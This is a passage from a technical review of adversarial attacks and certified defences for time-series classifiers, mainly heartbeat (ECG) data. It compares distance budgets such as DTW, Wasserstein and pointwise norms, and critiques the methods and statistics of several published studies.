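They started with nine candidates and kept the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are). They chose features that their search could reliably keep near the original value on part of one data set of human activity. This tests which features are convenient for the attacker, but not what people see. They rejected autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself. It was the only one of the nine that depended on the order of the values, though it is still the same for a series and its reversal.

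Only three of the four features they kept are independent, because the square of the root mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. When all the limits are zero, the budget fixes only three numbers, so a heartbeat of 96 samples can still vary in 93 independent ways. A value-based Wasserstein budget of zero at least fixes all 96 values and lets only their order change.

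This is worse for standardised data, because every series then has the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square. Even if the limits on these three features were zero, an attacker could replace a normal heartbeat with any infarction heartbeat in the data set, and only the limit on skewness or kurtosis could prevent it.

Belkhouja and Doppa object to norm budgets because the distance between genuine series of different classes can be smaller than the perturbation an attack needs. In a data set of chlorine concentrations, some series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other, which is about the size of the perturbations they obtained with the fast gradient sign method. This is a fair objection to a radius of 0.3, but it also applies to a budget on statistics, since on standardised data all the classes have the same values for three of the four features.

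Their attack transforms the series with a polynomial, x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each sample. It adjusts the coefficients to reduce the sum of two losses, one for missing the target label and one for changing the statistics. They argue that polynomials produce adversarial examples that additive perturbations cannot, but this can be true only when the attacker reuses one transformation on many series. For a single series, any x′ is x plus the perturbation x′ − x.

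The best evidence for the approach comes from adversarial training, in which a network also learns from altered series that keep their original labels. On the chlorine data, training with the new attack raised one network's accuracy on unaltered series from 83% to 96%. On a data set of synthetic control charts, it raised another network's accuracy from 90% to 97%. Training on examples from norm-based attacks tended to lower accuracy. The altered series were evidently useful for training, but this does not show that they would look realistic to an expert such as a cardiologist.

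Belkhouja and Doppa also derive a certificate, a guarantee that no change within some limit alters the label. They add Gaussian noise to the series many times, first with a mean of zero and then with a shifted mean, and bound how far the mean can shift before the most frequent label could change. They conclude that the label stays the same for every series whose mean is close enough to the original's. This does not follow, because correctly standardised series all have the same mean, and a classifier with this guarantee would have to give them all the same label. The argument can only support a guarantee about random noise with a shifted mean.

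### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) keeps the samples in order. It pairs the samples of two series so that the first samples are partners, the last samples are partners, every sample has at least one partner, and no two pairs cross. DTW is the smallest total difference over all such pairings. A computer finds it by filling in a table, using the recursion that Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) give in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*:

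C(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }.

Each entry is the difference between two samples plus the smallest of the entries above, to the left and diagonally above to the left. The bottom right entry, C(n, n), is the DTW. For the two spikes x = (0, 0, 1, 0) and y = (0, 1, 0, 0), the table is:

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 1 | y₃ = 0 | y₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
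| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DTW distance is 0 because the first zero of y pairs with both leading zeros of x, the two spikes pair with each other, and the last zero of x pairs with both trailing zeros of y. The diagonal path through the table gives the L1 distance when the differences are absolute. Some definitions of DTW square the differences, and the diagonal path then gives the squared L2 distance.

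The closely related Fréchet distance uses the same pairings, but it takes the largest difference in each pairing instead of the total, and then the smallest of these values over all pairings. The recursion has a maximum in place of the plus sign. If a person and a dog walk along two curves, each free to slow down or stop but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both complete their curves. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 between distributions is also called the Fréchet distance, but it is a different quantity.

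For the pulse series, with absolute differences, the results are as follows.

| Change | DTW, no band | DTW, band of 5 samples | Fréchet, no band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every sample by 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Add +0.1 and −0.1 in alternation | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Move the pulse 4 samples later | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the pulse 40 samples later | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Double the height of the pulse | 4 | 4 | 1 |

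DTW avoids one problem of the time-based Wasserstein distance, because under DTW a fast zigzag scores as high as a lift of the same size. DTW also distinguishes some rearrangements that the value-based distance cannot. For example, the series (0, 1, 2) and its reversal (2, 1, 0) have a value-based distance of 0 but a DTW distance of 4, because DTW does not allow pairings to cross in time and so cannot match every value to its equal.

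But DTW ignores how far samples move in time, whereas time-based transport counts every step. DTW also lets one sample match many others, while in transport each sample has a fixed mass that arrives only once. Widening the pulse from 4 samples to 40 gives a DTW distance of zero, because the four original samples can match all the new ones. The same change has an L1 distance of 36 and a value-based Wasserstein distance of 0.36. An attacker limited to a DTW distance of zero could therefore widen or delay a wave in a heartbeat, and cardiologists read both the width and the timing of waves.

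DTW also violates the triangle inequality, because it can repeat values without adding to the distance. The DTW distance from (0, 0, 2, 2) to (0, 1, 2, 2) is 1, and from (0, 1, 2, 2) to (0, 1, 1, 2) it is 0. But from (0, 0, 2, 2) to (0, 1, 1, 2) it is 2, because each of the two 1s must be matched with a 0 or a 2, which adds 1 to the distance.

The usual remedy is a Sakoe-Chiba band, which allows two samples to be paired only if they are at most w steps apart. *A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering* (2020) sets w at 5% of the series length, close to the 4.5% that earlier research found best on 48 data sets. For the pulse series, this is five samples. Moving the pulse by 4 samples still gives a distance of 0, but moving it by 40 now gives 8, the same as L1. The band therefore allows delays of up to w steps without adding to the distance, but doesn't align samples that are further apart.

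Other distances penalize warping itself. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall, 2022) compares nine distances that realign series. Weighted DTW multiplies each difference by a weight that grows with the gap in time. The moved pulse still scores 0, even after 40 steps, because the differences being weighted are all zero. Move-split-merge instead adds a fixed penalty c each time it repeats a sample or removes a repetition. A pulse that moves k steps scores 2kc, until flattening the old pulse and drawing a new one gives a smaller total. The graph-based transport distance behaves similarly, except that it allows pairs to cross. The Fréchet distance can also penalize shifts in time, if each point's position includes its time multiplied by a factor λ. If the differences in time and value are added, a pulse moved by 4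 samples is at a distance of 4λ or 1, whichever is smaller.

### Does a larger ball mean a better distance?

Belkhouja and colleagues make the most detailed case for DTW as a perturbation budget. They point out that a sound whose frequency shifts because its source is moving has a small DTW from the original sound but a large Euclidean distance. They then prove that, for the same bound δ, the DTW ball strictly contains the Euclidean one:

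{x′ : DTW(x, x′) ≤ δ} ⊃ {x′ : ‖x − x′‖₂² ≤ δ}.

The containment holds because DTW never exceeds the total for pairing samples at equal times, which here is the squared L2 distance. It is strict unless x is constant, in which case warping x changes nothing and the two balls are identical. This exception hardly affects the argument, since a heartbeat isn't constant.

They infer from the theorem that DTW has an "appropriate bias" for time series. As with the value-based Wasserstein ball, the larger size can only help a perfect attack, but it doesn't show whether the additional series look like the original. Half the squared L2 distance also has a larger ball for the same δ, yet it ranks every pair of changes exactly as L2 does. A distance that is 0 between all series has the largest possible ball. We also can't use size to choose between DTW and the value-based Wasserstein distance, because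 at a small enough budget each ball contains series that the other excludes. The widened pulse is at distance zero from the original under DTW but not under Wasserstein, while the reversal of (0, 1, 2) is at distance zero under Wasserstein but not under DTW.

The theorem weakens one of their own arguments. In a data set of human activity, they found series of different classes within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, while the standard gradient attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. They conclude that an L2 ball large enough for an attack may contain genuine members of another class. By the theorem, a DTW ball with the same bound also contains those series. DTW can exclude them only with a smaller bound, and a DTW ball with a smaller bound does not necessarily contain the L2 ball.

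Their attack also shows that some of the additional series look wrong. Computing DTW at every step of a search is slow, so they fix a random pairing in advance and reduce the total difference along it, which is never less than the DTW distance. The attack also rewards a large pointwise difference, to push the altered series out of the Euclidean ball. When the random pairing matched points far apart in time, the altered series no longer resembled the original, so they excluded such pairings, in effect adding a band because the full DTW ball was too large.

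Belkhouja and colleagues mapped the synthetic control charts by multidimensional scaling, which places each series on a flat map so that distances on the map match a chosen distance as closely as possible. With DTW, series of the same class sat closer together and the classes overlapped less than with L2. The classes overlapped as much with L1 and L∞ as with L2, on this data set and on a second one. If most series within a given distance of the original share its class, altering the original within that distance is less likely to change its true class.

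Holder and colleagues tested the wider claim on 112 data sets from the UCR archive, rather than just two. They clustered the series without using labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the true classes. The k-means algorithm represents each cluster by an average series, while k-medoids uses an actual member. Holder and colleagues also report results for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses labels.

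| Method | Euclidean distance | DTW |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 51.78% | 49.08% |
| k-medoids | 51.40% | 52.96% |
| Nearest neighbour | 72.36% | 76.74% |

DTW was significantly worse with k-means, perhaps because averaging series sample by sample blurs features that DTW had aligned. With k-medoids the difference was not significant. Move-split-merge did better than either distance under both clustering methods, at 54.16% and 55.69%. Holder and colleagues note that the best distances with k-medoids all explicitly penalize warping, and conclude that plain DTW allows too much warping for clustering.

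The nearest-neighbour result is probably the most relevant to a perturbation budget, because a small ball depends on what lies close to a series rather than on how whole classes group together. It favours DTW by about four percentage points, which is modest but real support. Series in the same class can also look different. For example, one of the archive's data sets records a man and a woman who either draw a gun or only pretend to. The labels distinguish gun from no gun, but many clustering algorithms separate the man from the woman instead. An attacker restricted to series of the right class could still turn one person's movement into the other's.

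### A certificate for DTW

A defender wants a certificate, which is a proof that no series in the ball changes the result. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such certificate for DTW. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of a series and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The certificate builds on randomized smoothing, a standard way to obtain L2 guarantees. Wasserstein smoothing adapts this method to a transport distance. The detector scores 1,000 copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and uses the median score. If an attacker moves the input by an L2 distance of r, the new median can't exceed the Φ(r/σ) percentile of the original input's noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the 84th percentile of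 those scores is below the threshold. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, no change with an L2 norm of up to 0.5 can trigger an alarm. The percentiles are estimates, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Liu and colleagues use the Keogh lower bound to connect L2 to DTW. With a band of w steps, an altered sample at time i can pair only with original samples between times i − w and i + w. The highest and lowest of those samples, Uᵢ and Lᵢ, form an envelope around the original curve. An altered sample outside the envelope differs from any permitted partner by at least its distance to the envelope. The square root of the sum of these squared distances is therefore a lower bound on DTW, defined here as the square root of the total squared difference between paired samples.

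The next step is to find a radius e such that every series outside the certified L2 ball has a Keogh bound of at least e. Any series with a DTW distance below e must then lie inside the L2 ball, where the decision is already safe. The DTW certificate therefore covers only changes that the L2 certificate already covers.

The DTW certificate e is also often zero. Let Δᵢ be the farthest that sample i can move without leaving the envelope, and let R = √(Σ Δᵢ²). If r ≤ R, an altered series can leave the L2 ball of radius r while staying inside the envelope, so e is 0. In the pulse series with a band of four samples, the four ones and the four zeros on each side can each move by 1, so R is √12, or about 3.46. Erasing the pulse changes the series by an L2 distance of only 2. Any detector that responds to this pulse therefore has an r below 2 and a DTW certificate of zero.

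When r exceeds R, Liu and colleagues give the radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ. This is too generous. Their derivation assumes that the cheapest way out of the ball is to exceed the envelope at a single sample, but spreading the excess over all samples in proportion to Δᵢ is cheaper and gives e = r − R. Take a series of 50 samples that alternates between 0 and 0.1, with a band of one step and an r of 1.76. The printed formula gives 1.51, and the correct minimum is 1.05. Raising every 0 by 0.25 and lowering every 0.1 by 0.25 has an L2 of 1.77, just outside the certified ball, but a DTW of 1.11. The printed radius would include this series, although nothing in the proof protects it.

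A wider band shrinks the certificate because it widens the envelope. On server data with stretches of 50 samples, widening the band from 2 to 10 cut the share of inputs with a nonzero radius from 83% to 71%, even by the printed formula.

Liu and colleagues report that their defence improves F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, by up to 18.7%. This is a difference in percentage points, from 0.761 for a defence with an L2 certificate to 0.948 for theirs. It comes from one detector (COUTA) on one data set (UCR-1), under a DTW attack with a budget of 1.0. The undefended detector scored 0.084 under the same attack. On the three other data sets in that comparison, the gain was between 7 and 11 points.

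For COUTA on UCR-1, the average certified radius was 0.177 and the largest was 0.413, so no input had a guarantee that extended to this budget of 1.0. Computing a certificate also doesn't change a detector's decisions, so the gain must come from other differences between the two defences, possibly the median score or the denoising step before scoring. The gain is evidence about resistance to only one attack.

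## Attacks held to a Wasserstein budget

Researchers first confined attacks to a Wasserstein ball in image classification, then applied the idea to heartbeat data four years later. In both fields, the reported success rates depend heavily on how well the attack searches the ball, so they are weaker evidence about the distance itself than they seem.

### Moving brightness between pixels

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treated the brightness of each pixel as mass and scaled every image so that its total mass was 1. A budget of 0.1 lets an attack move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two. Within this budget, they cut the accuracy of a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, from 94.7% to 3%.

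Wong and colleagues' attack is a form of projected gradient descent, and the projection is the hard part. Finding the nearest image in the ball means choosing a transport plan, which has n² entries for n pixels. They let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel. They also added an entropy term, which favours plans that spread mass over many destinations and allows the projection problem to be solved with a fast iterative method. The result always lies inside the ball, but it is usually not the nearest image.

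Hu and colleagues found that the attack often used less than 50% of its budget. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the shortfall on two random images of 400 pixels that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one of them onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of 0.5, but the approximate method gave between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the projection should have changed nothing because the image was already inside the ball, but it still reduced the distance to between 0.356 and 0.555. If the gradient steps are small, a projection like this keeps pulling the search back towards the original.

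Wu and colleagues used an exact projection to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.4% with a budget of 0.005. The approximate projection left accuracy at 65.6% with the same budget, and had needed a budget 20 times larger to reduce it to 3%. The gradient step also mattered. Hu and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack. At one budget, the classifier was still 94% accurate under Wong's attack. Larger steps reduced this to 88%, and making each step proportional to the gradient, instead of using only its sign, reduced it to 39%.

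The search method also affects how the perturbations look. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, and attributed this to the Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues could reproduce the effect only with a large entropy term, and with an accurate search the perturbations moved just a few pixels.

### A gradient step, a clip and a descent

A univariate series is easier to handle, because the Wasserstein distance has a closed form in one dimension. Wang and colleagues used this to build what they describe as the first Wasserstein attack on time series. It repeats three steps:

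1. Change the heartbeat in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.
2. Clip every sample to within a fixed L∞ radius of its original value.
3. If the Wasserstein distance from the original is still above the limit, take small steps down the gradient of that distance until it is not.

They call the clip and the descent together a two-step projection. The descent stops at the first series it reaches inside the ball, which need not be the nearest one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. (Their printed definition of the projection can't be what they ran. It selects the series in the ball with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the original, and that is the original itself.)

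The descent can also move samples back outside the clipping radius. If the distance is the value-based one, as seems likely from most of the paper's numbers, its gradient pulls each altered sample towards the original value of the same rank, not the original value at the same time. Suppose the original series is (0, 1), the clipping radius is 0.6, and the first two steps have produced (0.6, 0.4). The descent then moves the larger value, 0.6, up towards 1 and the smaller one down towards 0. If it kept running, it would end at (1, 0), which has a Wasserstein distance of 0 from the original and an L∞ distance of 1.

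The best success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays. Any wrong label counted as a success, and there are four possible wrong labels in ECG5000 but only one in each of the other two data sets. Wang and colleagues also point to a two-dimensional map of the data in which the classes of ECG5000 overlap more than those of ECG200. This explanation is not very convincing, since their networks classify ECG5000 more accurately than ECG200.

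On the two-class data sets, the success rate rose and then fell as either radius grew. The best possible success rate can't fall, because a larger ball contains everything in a smaller one. Wang and colleagues accept this and attribute the drop to the search, which they say works less well when the space is too large. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. Under the value-based distance, once the Wasserstein limit reaches the clipping radius, the descent no longer changes anything and the attack becomes ordinary L∞ projected gradient descent, which usually did worse in their tests.

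At a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, the changes to the heartbeats had L∞ norms of up to 0.2. Under the value-based distance, that budget allows at most four of the 96 samples in an ECG200 heartbeat to rise by 0.2, unless others fall to compensate. So the changes were either confined to a few samples or largely cancelled out.

Wang and colleagues also found that, of the two altered heartbeats at a distance of 0.99, the alteration was easier to see in the one made without clipping. A value-based distance of 0.99 would mean that samples moved by about one standard deviation on average, which anyone would notice, so this pair may be on a different scale from the rest. On either scale, the Wasserstein limit alone did not keep the change inconspicuous, and the L∞ limit helped.

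### Higher success at equal scale

Wang and colleagues claim that their attack succeeds more often than L∞ projected gradient descent "under the same perturbation scale". Since giving both attacks the same radius would be unfair, they generated the Wasserstein examples first and used the largest L∞ norm among them as the radius of the L∞ attack's ball. The Wasserstein attack had the higher success rate in most settings.

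This matching guarantees that every Wasserstein example lies inside the L∞ ball around its original. If the Wasserstein attack fools a network on 60 heartbeats, the L∞ ball around each of those 60 contains a successful alteration, and the balls around other heartbeats may too. An ideal L∞ search would therefore succeed at least as often as the Wasserstein attack. If the L∞ attack has a lower success rate, its search missed successful alterations, including ones the Wasserstein attack found.

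The gap therefore reflects how well the two searches worked and doesn't show which distance is better. The main text gives no step size or number of steps for either attack, so it is hard to tell why the L∞ search did badly. A simple check would be to start the L∞ search from the Wasserstein examples and keep the best series found, so that it could never do worse than the Wasserstein attack.

The paper also claims that the Wasserstein examples look more natural at equal success rates. Its evidence is plots of three randomly chosen heartbeats, in which the Wasserstein perturbations are visibly smaller. But L∞ projected gradient descent tends to use its whole budget, even when a smaller perturbation would succeed. A comparison at equal success would ideally use attacks that each minimize their own distance.

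### Minimising the distance instead of limiting it

Wessell ran that kind of comparison using the Carlini-Wagner method. The attack minimised the L2, L∞ or Wasserstein distance, or a mixture of L2 and Wasserstein, plus c times the misclassification term. Wessell attacked four networks on each of the three ECG data sets. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of the first layer takes the whole heartbeat as input. The other three slide short filters along the series: a convolutional network (CNN), a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a residual network (ResNet).

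Each attack altered 100 test heartbeats in 50 optimisation steps, with c between 0.0005 and 20. This search was much lighter than Carlini and Wagner's, which also tuned c separately for each image. For the tables, Wessell picked runs with success rates between 89% and 95% where possible, and averaged the distances over the successful examples only.

The next table gives those averages for ECG200, with the L2 attack before each arrow and the Wasserstein attack after it.

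| Network | Wasserstein | L1 per sample | DTW | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.039 → 0.006 | 0.064 → 0.197 | 4.4 → 12.4 | 0.21 → 0.57 |
| MLP | 0.026 → 0.005 | 0.044 → 0.120 | 4.0 → 9.3 | 0.21 → 0.42 |
| ResNet | 0.043 → 0.005 | 0.088 → 0.117 | 7.1 → 9.1 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| FCN | 0.066 → 0.006 | 0.185 → 0.189 | 12.5 → 13.8 | 0.47 → 0.66 |

In attacks on the CNN with real heartbeats, minimising the Wasserstein distance cut it to less than a sixth, while the other three distances roughly tripled. The samples moved by 0.197 on average, but the reported Wasserstein distance was only 0.006, so about 97% of the movement cancelled out, as the formulas predict.

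The side effect was much weaker on the ResNet, where L1 rose by a third, and on the FCN, where it hardly changed. But the effect on each network depended on the data set. On ECGFiveDays the ResNet showed the largest increase of all, from 0.032 to 0.114, while the FCN went from 0.128 to 0.183. On ECG5000 the increases ranged from about a fifth to nearly double. L1 rose in all twelve pairings of network and data set, though the size of the increase varied a lot.

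Some of the increase may be an artefact of how the search starts. In five of the eight pairings on the two-class data sets, the Wasserstein attack ended with an average L1 between 0.114 and 0.120. For the same five, the L2 attack ended anywhere between 0.032 and 0.088. If the networks determined how large a change was necessary, one would expect the Wasserstein figures to vary as well. Wessell's algorithm begins by adding random noise to the heartbeat. An L2 penalty shrinks every part of this noise, but a Wasserstein penalty has little effect on parts that cancel, so much of the noise probably just stays. (The algorithm as printed draws the noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, 50 steps would normally be too few to remove that much even under L2, so the real starting noise was presumably smaller.)

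An attacker could remove such noise by running a longer search with a small L2 term. But the noise is still a problem for the Wasserstein distance as a measure of visibility, because the distance barely distinguishes the noisy heartbeat from a cleaner one.

The L∞ attack gave the smallest Fréchet distance on all four ECG200 networks, between 0.17 and 0.34. This is unsurprising, since the Fréchet distance can't exceed the L∞ norm.

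Wessell lists the same accuracy as Wang and colleagues for every network on every data set, so the two works probably attacked the same networks. On ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, Wessell's Wasserstein attacks succeeded on about nine heartbeats in ten at an average distance of 0.005 to 0.007. If both works computed the same distance, then even a small ball held far more successful alterations than the two-step projection found when it gave Wang and colleagues their 62% and 74%.

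The same caution applies to differences in success rate within the thesis. The hardest target was the MLP on ECG5000, where the Wasserstein attack reached 90%, L2 about 80% and L∞ about 70%. The Carlini-Wagner method sets no limit on the distance, and with a large enough c the distance term hardly matters. If an attack still fails then, it has not found a misclassified series, even though any real heartbeat that the network assigns to another class would count as one.

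In a small trial on recordings of spoken digits, the Wasserstein attack again succeeded more often than the L2 attack, at 77% compared with 69%. Wessell is cautious about these figures because earlier attacks on a speech recogniser had succeeded every time.

### Mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein

For the mixtures, Wessell minimised (1 − α) · L2 + α · Wasserstein, with α between 0 and 1, hoping to combine the strengths of both distances. The results for L1 and the Wasserstein distance on ECG200 were as follows.

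| Attack | CNN: L1 | CNN: Wasserstein | ResNet: L1 | ResNet: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.120 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.097 | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| Wasserstein only | 0.197 | 0.006 | 0.117 | 0.005 |

Even at α = 0.9, L1 stayed at about half its value under the pure Wasserstein attack. A small L2 term can have this effect because many series are at almost the same Wasserstein distance from the original, and adding the L2 term favors those that stay close to it at each moment. For the FCN, however, L1 was higher at α = 0.9 (0.222) than with the Wasserstein distance alone (0.189).

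The results show no steady trend between the pure L2 and pure Wasserstein attacks. On ECG5000, the mixture with α = 0.75 changed the heartbeats more against the FCN than either pure attack, with an L1 change of 0.660, compared with 0.360 for pure L2 and 0.446 for pure Wasserstein. Wessell suggests that a lucky random start could account for some differences between mixtures. The weights are also hard to interpret because the two distances are in different units, so α = 0.5 does not give them equal influence.

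On the FCN and ResNet, some mixtures produced lower average L2 scores than the L2 attack. For the ResNet, the average was 0.006 with α = 0.75 and 0.023 with pure L2. Wessell reads such results as preliminary evidence for mixtures. But an ideal L2 search would return the successful alteration of a heartbeat that is closest in L2. In eight of the twelve pairings, at least one mixture had a lower average L2 score than the L2 attack at roughly the same success rate, so the L2 search must have stopped well short of the optimum. A mixture may well be easier to optimise in 50 steps with a shared value of c. That would be useful to an attacker, but it doesn't make the mixture a better measure of what people see, which Wessell tested separately with a group of medical readers.

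### Noise on the transport plan

Wong and colleagues explain why the usual methods of certifying a label fail for a Wasserstein ball. Many of these methods pass the range of values that each input can take through the network. In a ball of radius T under the cumulative-sum formula, any one sample can change by T if a neighbour changes by −T. A method that tracks ranges must therefore allow all 96 samples to change by T at once, a total absolute change of 96T, although the ball limits that total to 2T.

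Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoided this with random noise. For a series, let gᵢ be the amount of mass that moves from sample i to sample i + 1. Applying these flows gives

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + gᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ,

with no flow past either end. For two series with equal totals there is exactly one set of flows that turns one into the other, and gᵢ is the difference between their running totals at i. The sum of the |gᵢ| is therefore the time-based Wasserstein distance. In other words, a Wasserstein ball around the series is an L1 ball in the space of flows, and certificates for L1 balls already existed.

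The defence is a form of randomized smoothing. It adds independent Laplace noise (a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak) of standard deviation σ to every flow and averages the classifier's scores over many noisy copies. Let p be the average score of the winning class c. The label is safe within a radius ρ if

p ≥ e^(2√2·ρ/σ) · (1 − p).

To see why, suppose an attacker changes the flows by a total of ρ. The probability density of the noise then changes by a factor of at most e^(√2·ρ/σ). The winner's score can fall by that factor and its rivals' combined score can rise by it, so the condition contains the factor squared. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.016.

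Noise on the flows harms a classifier less than noise on the samples. Whatever leaves one sample arrives at its neighbour, so the total over a stretch of k samples changes only through the flows at its two ends. The variance of that total is at most 2σ², compared with kσ² for independent noise on each sample. On handwritten digits with σ = 0.01, Levine and Feizi kept 98% accuracy and certified a median radius of 0.0132, compared with at most 0.0062 using ordinary Laplace noise on the pixels. On CIFAR-10 the best median was only 0.0002. For the digits, the median radius at which an attack succeeded was about a hundred times the certified one, so either the certified radii were too conservative or the attack was too weak.

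The theorem assumes that the input is a probability distribution, whose values are non-negative and sum to 1. A standardised heartbeat does not meet this assumption. Wang and colleagues, who applied the defence to their own attack, repeat the assumption but do not explain in the main text how their heartbeats satisfy it.

In one dimension, the certificate does not require non-negative values. The flows exist whenever two series have equal totals, and the argument about the noise does not depend on the sign of a sample, so the certificate covers a ball in the signed Wasserstein distance. Because the totals must be equal, it does not cover even a slight upward shift of the whole heartbeat. It also does not cover a ball in the value-based distance, which is probably what the attack used.

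The certified radii on heartbeats are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.01 and averaged the scores of 100 noisy copies, where Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies and a lower confidence limit on p. Even if all 100 copies agree, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.97, which supports a radius of 0.012. Yet the reported share of certified heartbeats keeps falling until the radius reaches 0.1, so Wang and colleagues must have certified some heartbeats at radii well beyond 0.012. At 0.1, the condition requires p to be nearly two trillion times 1 − p. They apparently treated the average over 100 copies as exact. They also report a certified accuracy of 100% for radii below 0.01, although none of their networks is 100% accurate on unaltered heartbeats.

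A radius of 0.012 is tiny for a standardised heartbeat. It limits the total pointwise change to about 0.025, whereas the smallest average change in Wessell's ECG200 attacks was 0.044 per sample, or 4.2 over the heartbeat.

Wang and colleagues then tested smoothing with σ = 0.1 on attacked heartbeats that the undefended network had misclassified, so accuracy without the defence was zero. They counted how many correct labels smoothing restored. With a clipping radius of 0.1, it restored some when the Wasserstein distance was small, but the benefit was limited and constant above a distance of about 0.06. With a radius of 0.2, the benefit was very small at every distance.

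Even these gains are probably overstated, because the altered heartbeats were designed to fool the network without smoothing. An attacker who knew about the defence would target the smoothed network, as Levine and Feizi did in their own tests, estimating the gradient from 128 noisy copies at every step.

### Work since 2023

No attack or certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a Wasserstein ball around a single time series. New attacks on time series mostly still use pointwise norms. *Fre-CW* (2025) adapts the Carlini-Wagner method to forecasting, with an L2 distance and a frequency-based loss. *GENADA* (August 2026) trains a second network to produce perturbations in one pass, within an L∞ budget. In its basic version, the attack keeps only the sign of that network's output, so every sample moves up or down by the full budget. On a heartbeat, this would tend to produce the square waves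 that cardiologists easily recognise.

Research on robustness still often uses the Wasserstein distance, but mostly to define a ball around a whole data set. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) gives each small batch of training examples a shared budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) lets an attack split the probability of one data point among several altered versions. Two of the researchers behind Wasserstein smoothing have also moved in this direction. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, gives a guarantee on a model's accuracy when the whole distribution of inputs shifts.

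## What people notice in a plotted curve

A distance budget is meant to limit changes to those a person would not notice. "Notice" can refer to three different tasks, and a change can go undetected in one but not another. In a side-by-side comparison, the reader sees the original and altered curves and says whether they differ. In an oddity judgement, the reader sees one curve and says whether it looks genuine. In a class judgement, the reader says what the curve shows, such as a normal heartbeat or an infarction.

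| Change to a normal heartbeat | Different side by side? | Odd on its own? | Different class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the whole heartbeat by 0.1 | only on a large chart with a shared axis | no | no |
| Add the square waves of an L∞ attack | yes | yes | often not |
| Substitute another patient's normal heartbeat | yes | no | no |
| Substitute a real infarction | yes | no | yes |

In the study by Han and colleagues, specialists picked out the altered tracing 95% of the time, but they had a genuine tracing to compare it with. Their score therefore reflects both a side-by-side comparison and a judgement about which one looked odd.

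### Six readers and 219 heartbeats

To collect oddity judgements, Wessell asked six medical professionals from Emory University Hospital, all experienced in reading ECGs, to mark single heartbeats drawn as plain black lines as natural or computer generated. Thirteen heartbeats were real, and the other 206 came from attacks on three of the four networks, trained on ECG200 or ECG5000. As in the comparison of distances, Wessell chose settings with success rates just below 100%, because stronger attacks would have enlarged the perturbations without fooling the networks much more often.

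In the table, α is again the weight on the Wasserstein distance in the mixed attacks.

| Source | Heartbeats | Judged natural | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attack | 30 | 72 of 180 | 40.0% |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 30 | 76 of 180 | 42.2% |
| Mixture, α = 0.25 | 29 | 77 of 174 | 44.3% |
| Mixture, α = 0.75 | 30 | 78 of 180 | 43.3% |
| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 30 | 81 of 180 | 45.0% |
| Wasserstein attack | 28 | 77 of 168 | 45.8% |
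| L∞ attack | 29 | 75 of 174 | 43.1% |
| Real heartbeats | 13 | 40 of 78 | 51.3% |

The Wasserstein attack did best and the L2 attack worst, and the share rose fairly steadily with α. But Wessell found no significant difference between any of the pairs tested. Wessell gives a "confidence level" of only 0.2 that the L2 and Wasserstein results differ, and 0.29 that the L2 results differ from those for the mixture with α = 0.9. These are almost certainly p-values, because a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations, with each heartbeat as one observation, gives p-values of 0.19 and 0.29. If the L2 and Wasserstein attacks were equally convincing, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. A test for a trend from pure L2 to pure Wasserstein gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the rise with α could also be due to chance.

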